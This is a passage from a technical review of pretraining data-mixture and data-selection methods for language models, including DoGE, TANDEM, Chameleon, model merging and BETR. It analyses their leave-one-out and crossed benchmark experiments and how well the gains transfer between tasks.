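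The predicted loss is linear in the weights, so minimising it alone would put all the weight on the source with the highest score. Fan and colleagues replace the neglected terms of the expansion with a penalty of strength μ for moving far from the previous step's weights. The solution multiplies each weight by exp(ηsⱼ/μ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The proxy takes its training step with the new weights, and the process repeats. The average of the weights over the proxy's whole run becomes the fixed mixture for a larger model.

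Suppose a model has two parameters and the target's gradient is (2, 1). Sources A, B and C have gradients (3, 1), (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1). Their scores are 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for A, 2.5 for B and −1 for C. If the weights start out equal and η/μ is 0.2, the multipliers are 4.06, 1.65 and 0.82, and the new weights are 62%, 25% and 13%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that the target's loss will fall by 0.049, compared with 0.028 under equal weights.

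A gets more weight than B because its gradient is longer, even though B's gradient points exactly in the target's direction and A's is slightly off. C keeps 13% of the weight, even though its text makes the target harder to predict, because the penalty limits how far the weights can move in one step. A second step with the same gradients would cut C's weight to about 3%.

In the universal version of DoGE, a source's score includes the squared length of its own gradient, so a source can get more weight just because the model has not learned it yet. That term disappears when the target is outside the corpus. The score then depends only on how training on one kind of text affects performance on another, so the out-of-domain version estimates transfer more directly.

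### What a first-order argument leaves out

The expansion leaves out the curvature term ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss. This term contains products of the source weights. Without it, the formula makes the benefit of giving a source 70% of a step exactly seven times that of giving it 10%. DoGE partly makes up for this by recomputing the scores at every step, so a source loses weight once its gradient stops helping.

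DoGE also estimates the effect of only one training step. If some text is useless at first but prepares the model to learn from other text later, its score will be too low. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimisers that rescale each parameter's gradient. The scores are also noisy, because the proxy computes each one from a single batch of text.

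To first order, DoGE's inner product measures how much the loss on a source would drop if a copy of the model took one extra step on the validation text. *TANDEM* instead trains two copies for K steps, one on the training text alone and one on the validation text as well, and compares their losses on each source. In a test where small sources had to repeat, the final model's perplexity fell from 29.57 with K = 1 to 28.07 with K = 5, but only to 28.05 with K = 10.

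### Removing seven sources in turn

Fan and colleagues ran the experiment on SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama with seven sources. They made each source the target in turn and trained only on the other six. DoGE had access to 2 billion tokens from each remaining source and 50 million from the target. A proxy model with 82 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps to set the source weights, and a model with 124 million parameters then trained from scratch for 10,000 steps on the resulting mixture. At their batch size of 128 sequences of 512 tokens, 10,000 steps use about 655 million tokens, so even a source with a weight of 70% would not have to repeat any data.

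The baseline gives the six remaining sources equal weights. An "oracle" also trains on the removed source, with equal weights on all seven. All results are averages over two random seeds. The table shows perplexity on held-out text from the removed source, and its fifth column shows the share of the gap in loss between the baseline and the oracle that DoGE closed.

| Removed source | Uniform | DoGE | Oracle | Gap closed | Uniform, fine-tuned | DoGE, fine-tuned |
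|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 18.92 | 16.70 | 9.78 | 19% | 10.47 | 10.20 |
| Books | 82.57 | 63.89 | 66.43 | 118% | 65.73 | 56.94 |
| C4 | 89.56 | 63.96 | 70.69 | 142% | 71.24 | 56.91 |
| CommonCrawl | 81.65 | 57.77 | 67.06 | 176% | 65.75 | 51.17 |
| GitHub | 6.68 | 5.09 | 4.97 | 92% | 4.99 | 4.26 |
| Stack Exchange | 16.94 | 14.77 | 11.26 | 34% | 11.24 | 10.98 |
| Wikipedia | 58.04 | 53.87 | 17.61 | 6% | 18.38 | 17.71 |

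DoGE beats uniform weights on all seven sources, by margins far larger than the differences between seeds. No standard error exceeds 0.6, and the gain on CommonCrawl is almost 24 points. This is much firmer evidence than a one-point accuracy gain from a single run. But the gains vary widely between sources. On web text and books, the model does better than the oracle without seeing the target source, while on Wikipedia it improves little on uniform weights.

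The oracle is not the best model that could train on the target, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. It gives C4 and CommonCrawl, the two sources of web text, one seventh of the mixture each, or 29% together. When C4 is the target, DoGE gives CommonCrawl alone 72%. In Fan and colleagues' universal experiments, a 124M model with uniform weights over all seven sources reached a perplexity of 56.42 on C4, against 70.69 for the oracle. It also beat the DoGE models in the table on every source held out from them. Fan and colleagues do not explain the gap between the uniform model and the oracle. The oracle may have done worse because it had only 50 million target tokens to train on and would have needed nearly two passes over them, though that seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

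The last two columns show the results after another 1,000 steps of training on the target. Fine-tuning shrinks the advantage most, proportionally, where the target has the least in common with the other sources. DoGE's lead over uniform weights falls from 2.22 to 0.27 on arXiv, and from 25.6 to a still large 14.3 on C4. A better starting mixture therefore still helps after fine-tuning, but for specialised text it helps much less than the fine-tuning does.

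Fan and colleagues also tested languages, using Wikipedia articles in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian as sources and Catalan or Dutch as the target. For Catalan, DoGE gave Spanish 52% and French 34%, with only 7% for English, 4% for German and 2% for Russian. For Dutch, it gave the most weight to German (27%) and English (26%), but the weights were much closer to an even 20% each. A linguist would choose the same relatives, and the target's loss fell faster during training than with uniform weights. The split between Spanish and French was unstable, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points on each weight, although together they always received most of the weight. This test is in some ways the cleanest of the set because the boundary between languages is fairly clear, but every article comes from Wikipedia, so the source data already covers the format and many of the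 names and topics.

### The target's part in choosing the weights

The removed source never enters training, but it influences the mixture because every score uses its gradient. Although the held-out test text is new to the model, it comes from the same distribution as the 50 million tokens used to set the mixture weights. The experiment therefore shows that developers with a sample of a known target can find a better mixture for it, but it does not test whether a mixture prepares a model for text that nobody anticipated.

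Uniform weights are an easy baseline for DoGE to beat because they use no information about the target. A fairer baseline would use the same target sample in a different way, and the fine-tuned baseline, which trains with uniform weights and then on the sample, comes close to this. On arXiv it reaches 10.47, far better than the 16.70 that DoGE gets by using the sample only to set weights. Fine-tuning also does better on GitHub, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, while DoGE does better on books, C4 and CommonCrawl. The comparison is slightly unfair to DoGE, since fine-tuning adds a tenth more training steps, but the pattern is clear enough. A small sample is more useful for setting weights when the corpus has plenty of related text, and more useful as training data when it doesn't.

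A stricter version of the experiment would also keep the final test source out of the weight selection. With seven sources, a researcher could set one aside, choose weights that do well when each of the other six takes a turn as the target, and then test once on the source set aside. Repeating this for each of the seven sources would take 42 proxy runs. Fan and colleagues report about six hours for one run of the 82M proxy, so the total would be around 250 hours, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

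### Near twins in the remaining corpus

Removing some sources leaves a lot of similar text in the corpus. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl's web archive, so a corpus without C4 but with CommonCrawl still has much of the same kind of text. DoGE gives CommonCrawl 72% of the weight when C4 is the target, and C4 67% when CommonCrawl is the target. GitHub and Stack Exchange both contain code, and Stack Exchange gets 69% when GitHub is the target, while GitHub gets 64% when Stack Exchange is the target. Books has no single close match, but C4 and CommonCrawl together get 69% when it is the target.

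For C4 and CommonCrawl, then, the test mostly measures whether training on more web pages helps a model predict web pages. It does, which a developer could have predicted from the sources' names. SlimPajama's deduplication should have removed many exact copies, but the two sources still resemble each other. (Measuring the remaining overlap exactly takes the kind of audit covered later.) arXiv, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are harder and more interesting targets, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between DoGE and the oracle on them. They suggest that these sources require specific knowledge that other text hardly supplies.

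Training on a closely related source doesn't guarantee a large gain. When either Stack Exchange or GitHub is held out, DoGE favours the other almost equally, yet it closes 92% of the gap on GitHub and only 34% on Stack Exchange. Presumably a model learns more about code from discussions of it than it learns about discussion from code. DoGE's score can't represent this asymmetry, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order.

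The difficulty of the test also depends on which sources stay in the corpus. Magnusson and colleagues used Paloma, their collection of held-out text from many domains, and found that models trained only on Common Crawl fit many kinds of text very badly. Fan and colleagues' uniform baseline trained on six sources other than arXiv and reached a perplexity of 18.92 on arXiv. Stack Exchange and GitHub probably helped, because they contain formulas and markup like those in scientific papers. When arXiv was the target, DoGE gave these two sources its largest weights, 37% and 16%.

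### Whether reweighting beats uniform weights

*TANDEM* gives a theoretical reason to expect little from reweighting in the ordinary case where every target is also a training source. If the aim is the lowest average loss over the training sources, and each source's training loss equals its validation loss, then no other weighting beats uniform weights, because training with uniform weights minimises that average directly. The two losses are nearly equal when data is plentiful and the model sees each document once.

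The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum of its loss. Real runs don't, so another mixture could still improve somewhat on uniform weights. More importantly, the proof does not cover a target source that is missing from the training data. No weighting of the losses on six sources equals the loss on a seventh, so there is no particular reason to prefer uniform weights in that case. A well-chosen mixture should help most when a source is left out, and the results for C4 and CommonCrawl fit that expectation.

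Later tests of DoGE in the ordinary case gave mixed results. DoGE lowered the average perplexity of Fan and colleagues' 684M model from 16.53 with uniform weights to 15.81. *TANDEM* reports that DoGE did worse than uniform weights for a 160M model with plentiful data (26.60 against 25.74), although it took DoGE's weights from an earlier paper instead of running the method. When the corpus was cut to 300 million tokens and small sources had to repeat, DoGE did better than uniform weights (30.10 against 31.53), and TANDEM's own mixture reached 28.07.

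Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *CHAMELEON*, reran DoGE on SlimPajama with the same proxy and final model sizes as Fan and colleagues. Wikipedia's weight came out at 4%, compared with 15% originally. As a result, DoGE's perplexity on Wikipedia was 15.74, worse than the 12.42 from uniform weights, whereas Fan and colleagues had found an improvement from 12.05 to 11.44. The weights in the original study had barely changed between three proxy sizes, but that stability evidently doesn't guarantee that another team will get the same mixture.

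Chameleon, proposed by Xie and colleagues, sets weights without a target. It trains an 82M proxy for 2,000 steps on a uniform mixture, runs 4,000 samples from each source through it and averages the model's internal representations into one vector per source. The score of source *i* is the *i*th diagonal entry of Ω(Ω + kλI)⁻¹, where Ω is the matrix of inner products between these vectors, *k* is the number of sources and λ is a small constant. The score is high when a combination of the other sources' vectors cannot reproduce that source's vector. For pretraining, Chameleon gives more weight to sources with low scores, which share a lot with the rest. The idea is that shared content is the most useful for general learning. Finding the weights takes 0.8 GPU-hours, compared with 6.3 for DoGE and 56 for training the 684M model.

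The improvement in perplexity depends on how the sources are averaged. Xie and colleagues take the plain mean of the seven perplexities, which falls from 24.20 with uniform weights to 22.31 with Chameleon, or about 8%. The sources with the highest perplexity, books and web text, dominate that mean. Averaging the losses before converting to perplexity, as Fan and colleagues do, gives 16.3 and 15.9 from the same table, a fall of only about 2%.

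In Chameleon's "transfer to new domains" experiment, Xie and colleagues reused the proxy model trained on SlimPajama to compute weights for 17 sources in the Pile, some of them absent from SlimPajama. They then trained the final model on all 17, so this was not a leave-one-out test. Average perplexity fell from 23.05 with the Pile's manually chosen weights to 19.94, and the extra computation was less than a hundredth of DoGE's. This is good evidence that developers can update a mixture with little extra computation when they add data. Because Chameleon uses no target, it would also suit a strict test on an absent source, if that source were removed from both the proxy's corpus and the final one.

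### Lower perplexity and better task scores

Fan and colleagues measured only perplexity in the leave-one-out experiments, so it is unclear whether those gains would show up in benchmark scores. In their universal experiments, which partly address this, four mixtures of the seven sources ranked in the same order on average perplexity and on average accuracy over six tasks, with DoGE first on both. Its accuracy was 1.7 points above the uniform baseline. Most of that gain came from COPA, a test of cause and effect, which rose from 58% to 62%, and SciQ, which rose from 61.8% to 65.0%. Two of the other benchmarks, WiC and WinoGrande, stayed within about a point of the 50% expected from guessing.

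Xie and colleagues provide a better test because they compare five mixtures in three settings and measure accuracy on 13 tasks. They tuned one mixture, RegMix, for the loss on CommonCrawl, and it put 92% of its SlimPajama weight there. RegMix has the worst average perplexity in all three settings, yet its accuracy is always well above the baseline's. The correlations below are calculated from their tables, and a negative value means that lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy.

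| Setting | Average perplexity and accuracy | Perplexity on Common Crawl text and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, 684M model | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| SlimPajama, 1.2B model | −0.29 | −0.68 |
| The Pile | +0.14 | −0.98 |

Each row covers only five mixtures, so any single number could be a fluke, but the second column is stronger every time. Fit to web text seems to predict these benchmarks better than average fit to all the text. This makes sense because the 13 tasks are mostly about everyday situations, reading and school science, and none tests code or advanced mathematics. On the Pile, RegMix and Chameleon score 39.6% and 39.7% on the tasks, although their average perplexities are 30.17 and 19.94. Much of RegMix's high average comes from text such as the proceedings of the European Parliament, where its perplexity is 131.80. Poor fit to those proceedings does not hurt a model on questions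 about everyday physics.

The value of a perplexity gain depends on the kind of text, which creates a problem for leave-one-out tests. Gains on C4 and CommonCrawl are the most likely to carry over to common benchmarks, but removing either source leaves similar text in the corpus. A gain on arXiv is better evidence of transfer between kinds of text, but there is less reason to expect it to raise the usual benchmark scores.

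*TANDEM* reports that, when data was scarce, its mixture cut perplexity from 31.53 to 28.07 while average accuracy over seven tasks barely changed, from 32.85% to 32.92%. This is no evidence that the drop in perplexity was useless, because the 160M models were too weak for these accuracies to reflect an improvement in general ability. On ARC Challenge, where guessing would get 25%, the model with uniform weights scored 26% and the one with TANDEM's mixture 20%. On PIQA, where guessing would get 50%, they scored 45% and 41%.

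### Estimating many removals by merging models

Leave-one-out tests need a separate training run for each part removed, so a corpus with many parts needs many runs. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, tried to avoid most of those runs. An ablation removes a component to see what difference it makes. Their method trains one model on each part of the corpus, starting every model from the same partly trained "seed". To estimate how a model trained on parts A and B together would perform, they average the two models' parameters, (θ_A + θ_B)/2, and evaluate the merged model. They can reuse each model in other combinations.

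They tested the idea mostly with 130M models on scientific papers divided by field and year, and on Wikipedia divided by topic. For many pairs and triples of parts, they trained a model on the combined data and compared its perplexity with the merged model's. On nine subsets of Paloma, which contain text from outside the training parts, the two perplexities had correlations of 0.96 for pairs of paper collections, 0.95 for triples and 0.99 for pairs of Wikipedia topics. Averaging the separate models' perplexities without merging the models gave lower correlations of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.94. The merged model's correlations were also lower on text from the training parts, at 0.85, 0.77 and 0.95.

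The best way to merge the small models depends on how the parts differ in size. For pairs of scientific fields, averaging the models within each field and then averaging the two results gave the best estimate, with a correlation of 0.98. When one part was a scientific field and the other a much smaller Wikipedia topic, a single average over all the small models did best (0.99), and the two-stage average fell to 0.81. A developer would have to know which method to use before having any real runs to check it against.

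Merging can take much less compute than training a separate model for each pair of sources. Evaluating all 231 pairs of 22 scientific fields takes about 640 GPU-hours with merging, against 2,688 with separate training runs. With 128 smaller parts, there are 8,128 pairs, and separate training would take 81,280 GPU-hours, whereas merging needs only 128 trained models. Merged models with 130 million parameters also predicted the ranking of fully trained models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.93.

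A high correlation shows that merging ranks mixtures correctly, but the perplexity it gives for each one may still be wrong. The correlation also doesn't measure how much any source transfers. It means only that transfer can be tested with less compute. The experiments fixed the number of parts in each mixture and did not vary their proportions, so they do not cover the small changes in weight that most mixture research studies. Na and colleagues leave open how much seed training the models must share before they can be merged. In their tests, every model trained first on 42 billion tokens of books and English Wikipedia, then on at most 27 billion tokens of its own data. This is a particular problem for leave-one-out tests, because the seed model has already trained on Wikipedia, so dropping a Wikipedia topic from the merge removes it only from the second stage.

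## Selecting data for one set of benchmarks and testing on another

DoGE needs a sample of text from its target, but developers usually care about tasks. For a task, a benchmark's training questions can serve as the sample. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, from a team at Apple in July 2025, takes this approach with BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), which picks web documents that resemble benchmark questions. The paper's crossed experiment is more useful here than the method. The team selected data for one set of benchmarks and then for a second set, trained a model on each selection, and tested both models on both sets.

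### How BETR ranks documents

The team first turns each benchmark training example into a short document containing the question, the answer and any supporting text. They then use an embedding model, which maps similar texts to similar vectors, to embed these documents and a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool.

The method then ranks the 10 million documents by similarity to each benchmark example, and a document's score is its best rank for any example. A page on boiling points that is third closest to one chemistry question therefore scores very well, even if it is unrelated to the other 14,000 or so examples. To reach the top tenth of scores, a document has to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one example. Even these documents are far from copies of the questions, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean vectors pointing the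 same way. Averaging over all the examples, which favours pages that are moderately close to everything, gave worse training data. The resulting model averaged 58.2% on ten benchmarks, against 62.2% with the best-rank rule.

Finally, the team trains FastText, a very fast classifier that looks only at words and word pairs, to separate the top 10% of the sample from the rest. The team scores the whole pool with it and keeps the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the pool's tokens. FastText is right only about 75% of the time. Language models used as classifiers were right up to 82% of the time but did not select better data, and the team has no explanation for this.

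### Why document selection bears on mixtures

BETR selects documents instead of weighting domains. It can be thought of as a mixture in which each document is its own domain and all selected tokens have equal weight. Selection also changes the shares of topics and formats in the corpus, as a new mixture would. More importantly, the crossed design tests whether text chosen for one kind of task helps with another. The same question applies to mixtures, so a researcher could use the design with domain weights.

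The size of the gains may not carry over to mixtures, though, because BETR can pick the useful pages within a topic, while a mixture gives every page in a topic the same weight. All the text also comes from English web crawls, so the experiment does not cover trade-offs such as the one between web text and code.

The team also aimed BETR at text from well-known sources instead of benchmarks, which is closer to choosing domains. A source's reputation was a poor guide to its value as a target. Models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered data, averaged 56.0% on the ten benchmarks. Selecting web pages that resembled GitHub or arXiv lowered the average to 52.3% and 52.6% respectively. Pages resembling Wikipedia (55.9%) or Stack Exchange (56.3%) made almost no difference, while pages resembling DM Mathematics, a set of generated school mathematics problems,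 raised it to 60.4%. The question-and-answer form of DM Mathematics may have helped, but Stack Exchange has the same form and brought almost no gain.

### Two target suites and two test suites

The team's Core suite has ten benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA, TriviaQA, SciQ, WebQuestions (short factual questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The Noncore suite has 39 others, including BoolQ, OpenBookQA and MathQA. They come from the 53 tasks that *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) assembled for comparing training sets, excluding any that overlap with Core. Fifteen of the 39 test symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic, algorithms and logic puzzles, which Core hardly covers.

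For Core, the team used only the benchmarks' training questions, with the same number from each. They ran the experiment on two pools: DCLM-RefinedWeb, with 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC, with 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are model-written rephrasings of web pages. The main comparison is with DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues' filter, which is also a FastText classifier but was trained to favour text that resembles Reddit explanations and instruction-following examples. All the filters in the table keep 10% of the pool's tokens. Each model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

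| Training data | Core, RefinedWeb pool | Noncore, RefinedWeb pool | Core, Nemotron pool | Noncore, Nemotron pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR, aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On the RefinedWeb pool, the Core-targeted model scores 1.5 points higher than the Noncore-targeted one on Core and 2.2 points lower on Noncore. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, it scores 1.7 points higher on Core and 2.1 points lower on Noncore. The Noncore-targeted model and DCLM-Baseline are practically tied on both suites. Their 0.2-point difference on Core is within the noise, since ten repeated runs of a similar model had a standard deviation of 0.24.

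The gain from selecting data for Core does not extend to Noncore, but a reader who saw only the Core results would conclude that Core targeting produces better data. Data selected for Noncore from the same pool, with the same method and the same 10% cut, raised the Noncore average by 2.2 points. This rules out the possibility that Noncore scores are simply hard to move, like the MathQA scores of the small TiKMiX models.

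The four scores also give a measure of specialisation. Write S(a, b) for the score on suite *b* of the model whose data the team chose for suite *a*, with C for Core and N for Noncore:

S(C, C) − S(N, C) − S(C, N) + S(N, N) = 66.5 − 65.0 − 44.2 + 46.4 = 3.7

If one dataset raised scores on both suites by the same amount, that amount would cancel out of the sum. The same sum is 3.0 on the Nemotron pool. The sum is only a rough measure because points on Core and Noncore are not equally hard to gain.

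Compared with unfiltered RefinedWeb data, aiming at Core gained 3.2 points on Core and aiming at Noncore gained 1.7, so a little over half of the possible improvement came from data chosen for other benchmarks. In the other direction there was no average transfer at all. But on the Nemotron pool, Core-targeted data gained 3.5 points on Noncore, out of the 5.6 that direct targeting achieved. How far a narrow target transfers evidently depends on the pool. (The Nemotron comparison has a complication: a tenth of that pool is only 630 billion tokens, so the models trained on the filtered data must have gone through it more than twice.)

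The zero for Core-targeted RefinedWeb data is an average of gains and losses. Relative to unfiltered data, the model gained 3.5 points on language understanding, 1.1 on world knowledge, 0.7 on commonsense reasoning and 0.3 on reading comprehension, and lost 1.7 on symbolic problem solving. Symbolic tasks also account for about half of the 2.2-point gap between the two BETR models on Noncore, and reading comprehension accounts for most of the rest. The reversal therefore comes largely from skills that the Core benchmarks barely test.

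### Compute multipliers

The Apple team's headline result is a compute multiplier. If dataset A has a multiplier of 2 over dataset B, a model trained on A needs half as much computation to reach the same accuracy. For each of 11 datasets, the team trained 53 models with between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters, on between 1.1 and 152 billion tokens. It then fitted the bits-per-byte on each benchmark as

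L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants to fit. A second, S-shaped curve turns bits-per-byte into accuracy. From the two curves the team calculated how much computation each dataset needs for a given accuracy, and averaged the ratios over the range of accuracies.

Core-targeted data had a multiplier of 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline on the RefinedWeb pool. On the Nemotron pool, its multiplier was 2.5 over DCLM-Baseline and 2.8 over Nemotron-CC's own high-quality subset. Its multiplier over unfiltered data was 4.7 on both pools. These effects are large, but they are all for Core. The team fitted no such curves for Noncore. There, the 6.7B model trained on Core-targeted RefinedWeb data only tied with the one trained on unfiltered data, so the multiplier was presumably about 1.

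The multipliers for Noncore-targeted data are better evidence of generalisation, since the team tested on none of the benchmarks it had targeted. On the RefinedWeb pool, this data had an overall multiplier of 3.1 over unfiltered data, compared with 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline. The multiplier was 13.5 on ARC Easy, 10.2 on ARC Challenge and 7.9 on MMLU, but only 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.5 on PIQA. A model trained on this data would therefore need twice as much computation to do as well on PIQA as one trained on unfiltered data. Noncore includes OpenBookQA, which closely resembles ARC, as well as graduate-level science questions and trivia from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The gains seem to have been mostly on benchmarks that closely resemble one of the targets.

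### The number of targets

The team also varied the number of Noncore benchmarks it targeted. It put all 39 in two random orders, selected data for the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 39, and measured accuracy on Core. Accuracy stayed flat up to five targets and then rose with each larger set, in both orders and on both pools. The team concludes that targeting diverse benchmarks selects generally useful text.

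Diversity is one possible reason; another is that a longer list of targets is more likely to include something close to a Core benchmark. In one order, the first five targets were law-school logic puzzles, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), language identification, graduate science and arithmetic. *Jeopardy!* was added only when the list grew to ten, and OpenBookQA only when it grew to 39. In the other order, OpenBookQA was among the first 20.

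SQuAD could also have flattened the start of the curve. It is a large benchmark, it is among the first two targets in both orders, and the team did not balance the number of examples per benchmark for Noncore. Adding a small benchmark to SQuAD early on may have barely changed which documents the method selected. Adding the 39 benchmarks in order of their closeness to Core, and then in the reverse order, would separate the effect of the number of benchmarks from the effect of their similarity to Core.

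### Measuring the distance between tasks

The Apple team's single-target experiment can be used to measure how close two tasks are, instead of judging by subject and format. For each of the ten Core benchmarks, the team used BETR to select data for that benchmark alone, trained a 6.7B model on 140 billion tokens of it, and tested the model on all ten. The next table shows accuracy changes in percentage points relative to a model trained on unfiltered RefinedWeb data.

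| Data chosen for | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | ARC Challenge | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +5.4 | +3.8 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −18.1 |
| PIQA | +4.4 | +4.4 | −0.4 | +2.8 | −16.4 |
| MMLU | −5.3 | −4.1 | +25.6 | +8.2 | −8.4 |
| ARC Challenge | +2.0 | +2.2 | +21.0 | +12.4 | −8.4 |
| TriviaQA | −5.7 | −3.1 | +14.8 | +4.7 | +15.1 |
| All ten Core benchmarks | +3.8 | +3.1 | +21.5 | +10.7 | +6.7 |

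One way to measure how close task *a* is to task *b* is to divide the gain on *b* from data chosen for *a* by the gain on *b* from data chosen for *b*. By this measure HellaSwag and PIQA are close, at 86% (3.8/4.4) from HellaSwag to PIQA and 81% from PIQA to HellaSwag. MMLU is far from both. Data chosen for MMLU lowered the HellaSwag and PIQA scores by almost as much as data chosen for each benchmark raised them, which gives a closeness of about −95% to each.

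Wang and colleagues, by contrast, treated HellaSwag and MMLU as in-domain and PIQA as out-of-domain. If the TiKMiX mixture did target HellaSwag, the gain on PIQA is what we would expect from the Apple table, and calling it out-of-domain transfer overstates it.

Selecting data for one benchmark can improve results on another without the reverse being true. Data chosen for TriviaQA improved MMLU by 58% as much as data chosen for MMLU did, but data chosen for MMLU lowered the TriviaQA score by 8.4 points. A single split into in-domain and out-of-domain benchmarks cannot represent this, because the distance between two tasks depends on which one the developers tuned for.

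The unfiltered model scored only 27.4% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. According to the paper, this is about the smallest scale at which models do better than chance on this benchmark. Some of the 25.6-point jump may come from the model learning to answer in the letter format rather than learning much more about the subjects. The distances may also change with the pool, model size and selection method.

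Half of the ten single-target models had a lower Core average than the unfiltered model. Of the five that did better, four did so only because of their MMLU scores. The model trained on data selected for all ten targets had the best average, 62.3%, and was among the top four on every benchmark.

### Problems with the comparison

The Core and Noncore sides of the crossed design are not quite equal. When targeting Noncore, the team used every available example, including test questions, so the Noncore-targeted model's score of 46.4 is not a clean held-out result. The team removed test questions from the RefinedWeb pool only for Core, so documents close to a Noncore test question, including pages that reproduce it, could have entered the training data.

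The team checked on Core whether this leakage matters. Targeting test questions rather than training questions raised the score from 62.3% to 62.4%, and skipping decontamination raised it to 62.5%. Both differences are within the noise. Each test made only one of these changes, whereas the Noncore condition made both. The results are still reassuring, because a method that gained mainly by finding leaked questions should have gained more from either change.

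The comparison with DCLM-Baseline avoids this problem, because no Noncore questions were used to train its filter, but it has another. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments and chose the heuristic filters, the method of extracting text from web pages and the quality classifier largely by scores on MMLU, on an average of 22 tasks and on the average of all 53 tasks in their suite. The Noncore benchmarks are 39 of those 53. DCLM-Baseline is therefore not neutral, since Li and colleagues tuned it for Noncore and much of Core, though through human decisions rather than an explicit target.

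This helps explain why DCLM-Baseline and the Noncore-targeted data tied, since both were developed with broad suites in mind. The Core-targeted model's 2.1-point loss on Noncore was measured against data that developers had tuned for Noncore. Compared with unfiltered data, the closest thing to a neutral reference, the Core-targeted model broke even on one pool and gained on the other. Narrow targeting gave up potential gains on other benchmarks, but on average it didn't make the model worse than no selection.

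The team calls the Noncore-targeted model's score on Core "evaluation-blind", and no Core question went into choosing its documents. But the design of the method was not blind to Core, because the team picked BETR's settings, such as the best-rank rule and the use of individual examples instead of averages, by comparing Core accuracy. Some of these choices made a difference of three or four points.

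### Goodhart's law

The Apple team interprets the reversal as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this view, Core scores used to indicate general ability because nobody selected data specifically to raise them. The team argues that the same thing happens more slowly whenever researchers revise a dataset after looking at benchmark scores, and notes that some selection methods optimise for only one or two benchmarks.

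The Core-targeted model is better at the Core tasks, but its Noncore average is lower than its Core average would predict. For the other three RefinedWeb datasets, the two averages rise together, and a line through them predicts a Noncore score of about 48.5 for a model that scores 66.5 on Core. The Core-targeted model scored 44.2, so its effective robustness is roughly minus four points. A line through three points gives only a crude estimate, but the negative sign is hard to dispute.

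Two papers from 2026 reran BETR on smaller models. Kim and colleagues used it to select data for seven benchmarks (both ARC sets, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG, another test of everyday scenes) and also tested on four others. They used two corpora and models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. In all four combinations of corpus and model size, BETR raised the average on the targeted benchmarks by 0.4 to 4.1 points compared with random selection, and lowered the average on the others by 3.1 to 5.2 points. Most of the loss came from LAMBADA, which fell by 10 to 19 points, while the other three untargeted benchmarks stayed within 2.3 points of random selection. In the earlier Apple table, data chosen for either ARC set, SciQ, PIQA or HellaSwag alone also lowered LAMBADA, by 3 to 13 points.

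The method may have contributed as much to the loss as the narrow target did. Kim and colleagues also tried a filter that ignores meaning and keeps the fifth of the documents that bring the corpus's word frequencies closest to those of the target benchmarks. With the same seven benchmarks as targets, this filter gained 1.8 to 3.6 points on them and stayed within 0.9 points of random selection on the other four. The team then used this filter with the 3.33B model in a small crossed design, targeting either the seven benchmarks or BoolQ, SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and LAMBADA.

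| Corpus | Data chosen for | Seven benchmarks | Three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | The seven | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| DCLM | The three | 61.3 | 59.6 |
| DCLM | Random selection | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | The seven | 64.6 | 53.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | The three | 61.1 | 54.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Random selection | 62.8 | 52.6 |

Data chosen for the seven benchmarks helped on both suites, and it helped on the three almost as much as data chosen for them. Data chosen for the three lowered scores on the seven by about 1.7 points. Transfer was also one-sided in the Apple experiment, and in both experiments data chosen for the larger set of targets transferred better than data chosen for the smaller set. This fits the idea that broad targets are safer, but there are only two experiments, and the sets also differ in the kinds of tasks they contain.

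Merging data selected separately for several benchmarks can remove the benefit of selection. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tested BETR with a 1.2B model and six benchmarks. Models trained on data selected for one benchmark and tested on that benchmark averaged 3.9 points above random selection. A single model trained on six merged selections, each a sixth of the size, averaged 0.5 points below. The first average comes from six specialist models and the second from one generalist, so they measure different things. The merged selection also did much worse than the Apple team's joint targeting, which selects documents using all the examples together. The researchers did not remove duplicates from the merged set, and call this simple mixture a lower bound. Their own method, which picks documents that activate the same neurons in an existing model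 as the target questions do, kept a gain of 3.6 points after merging.

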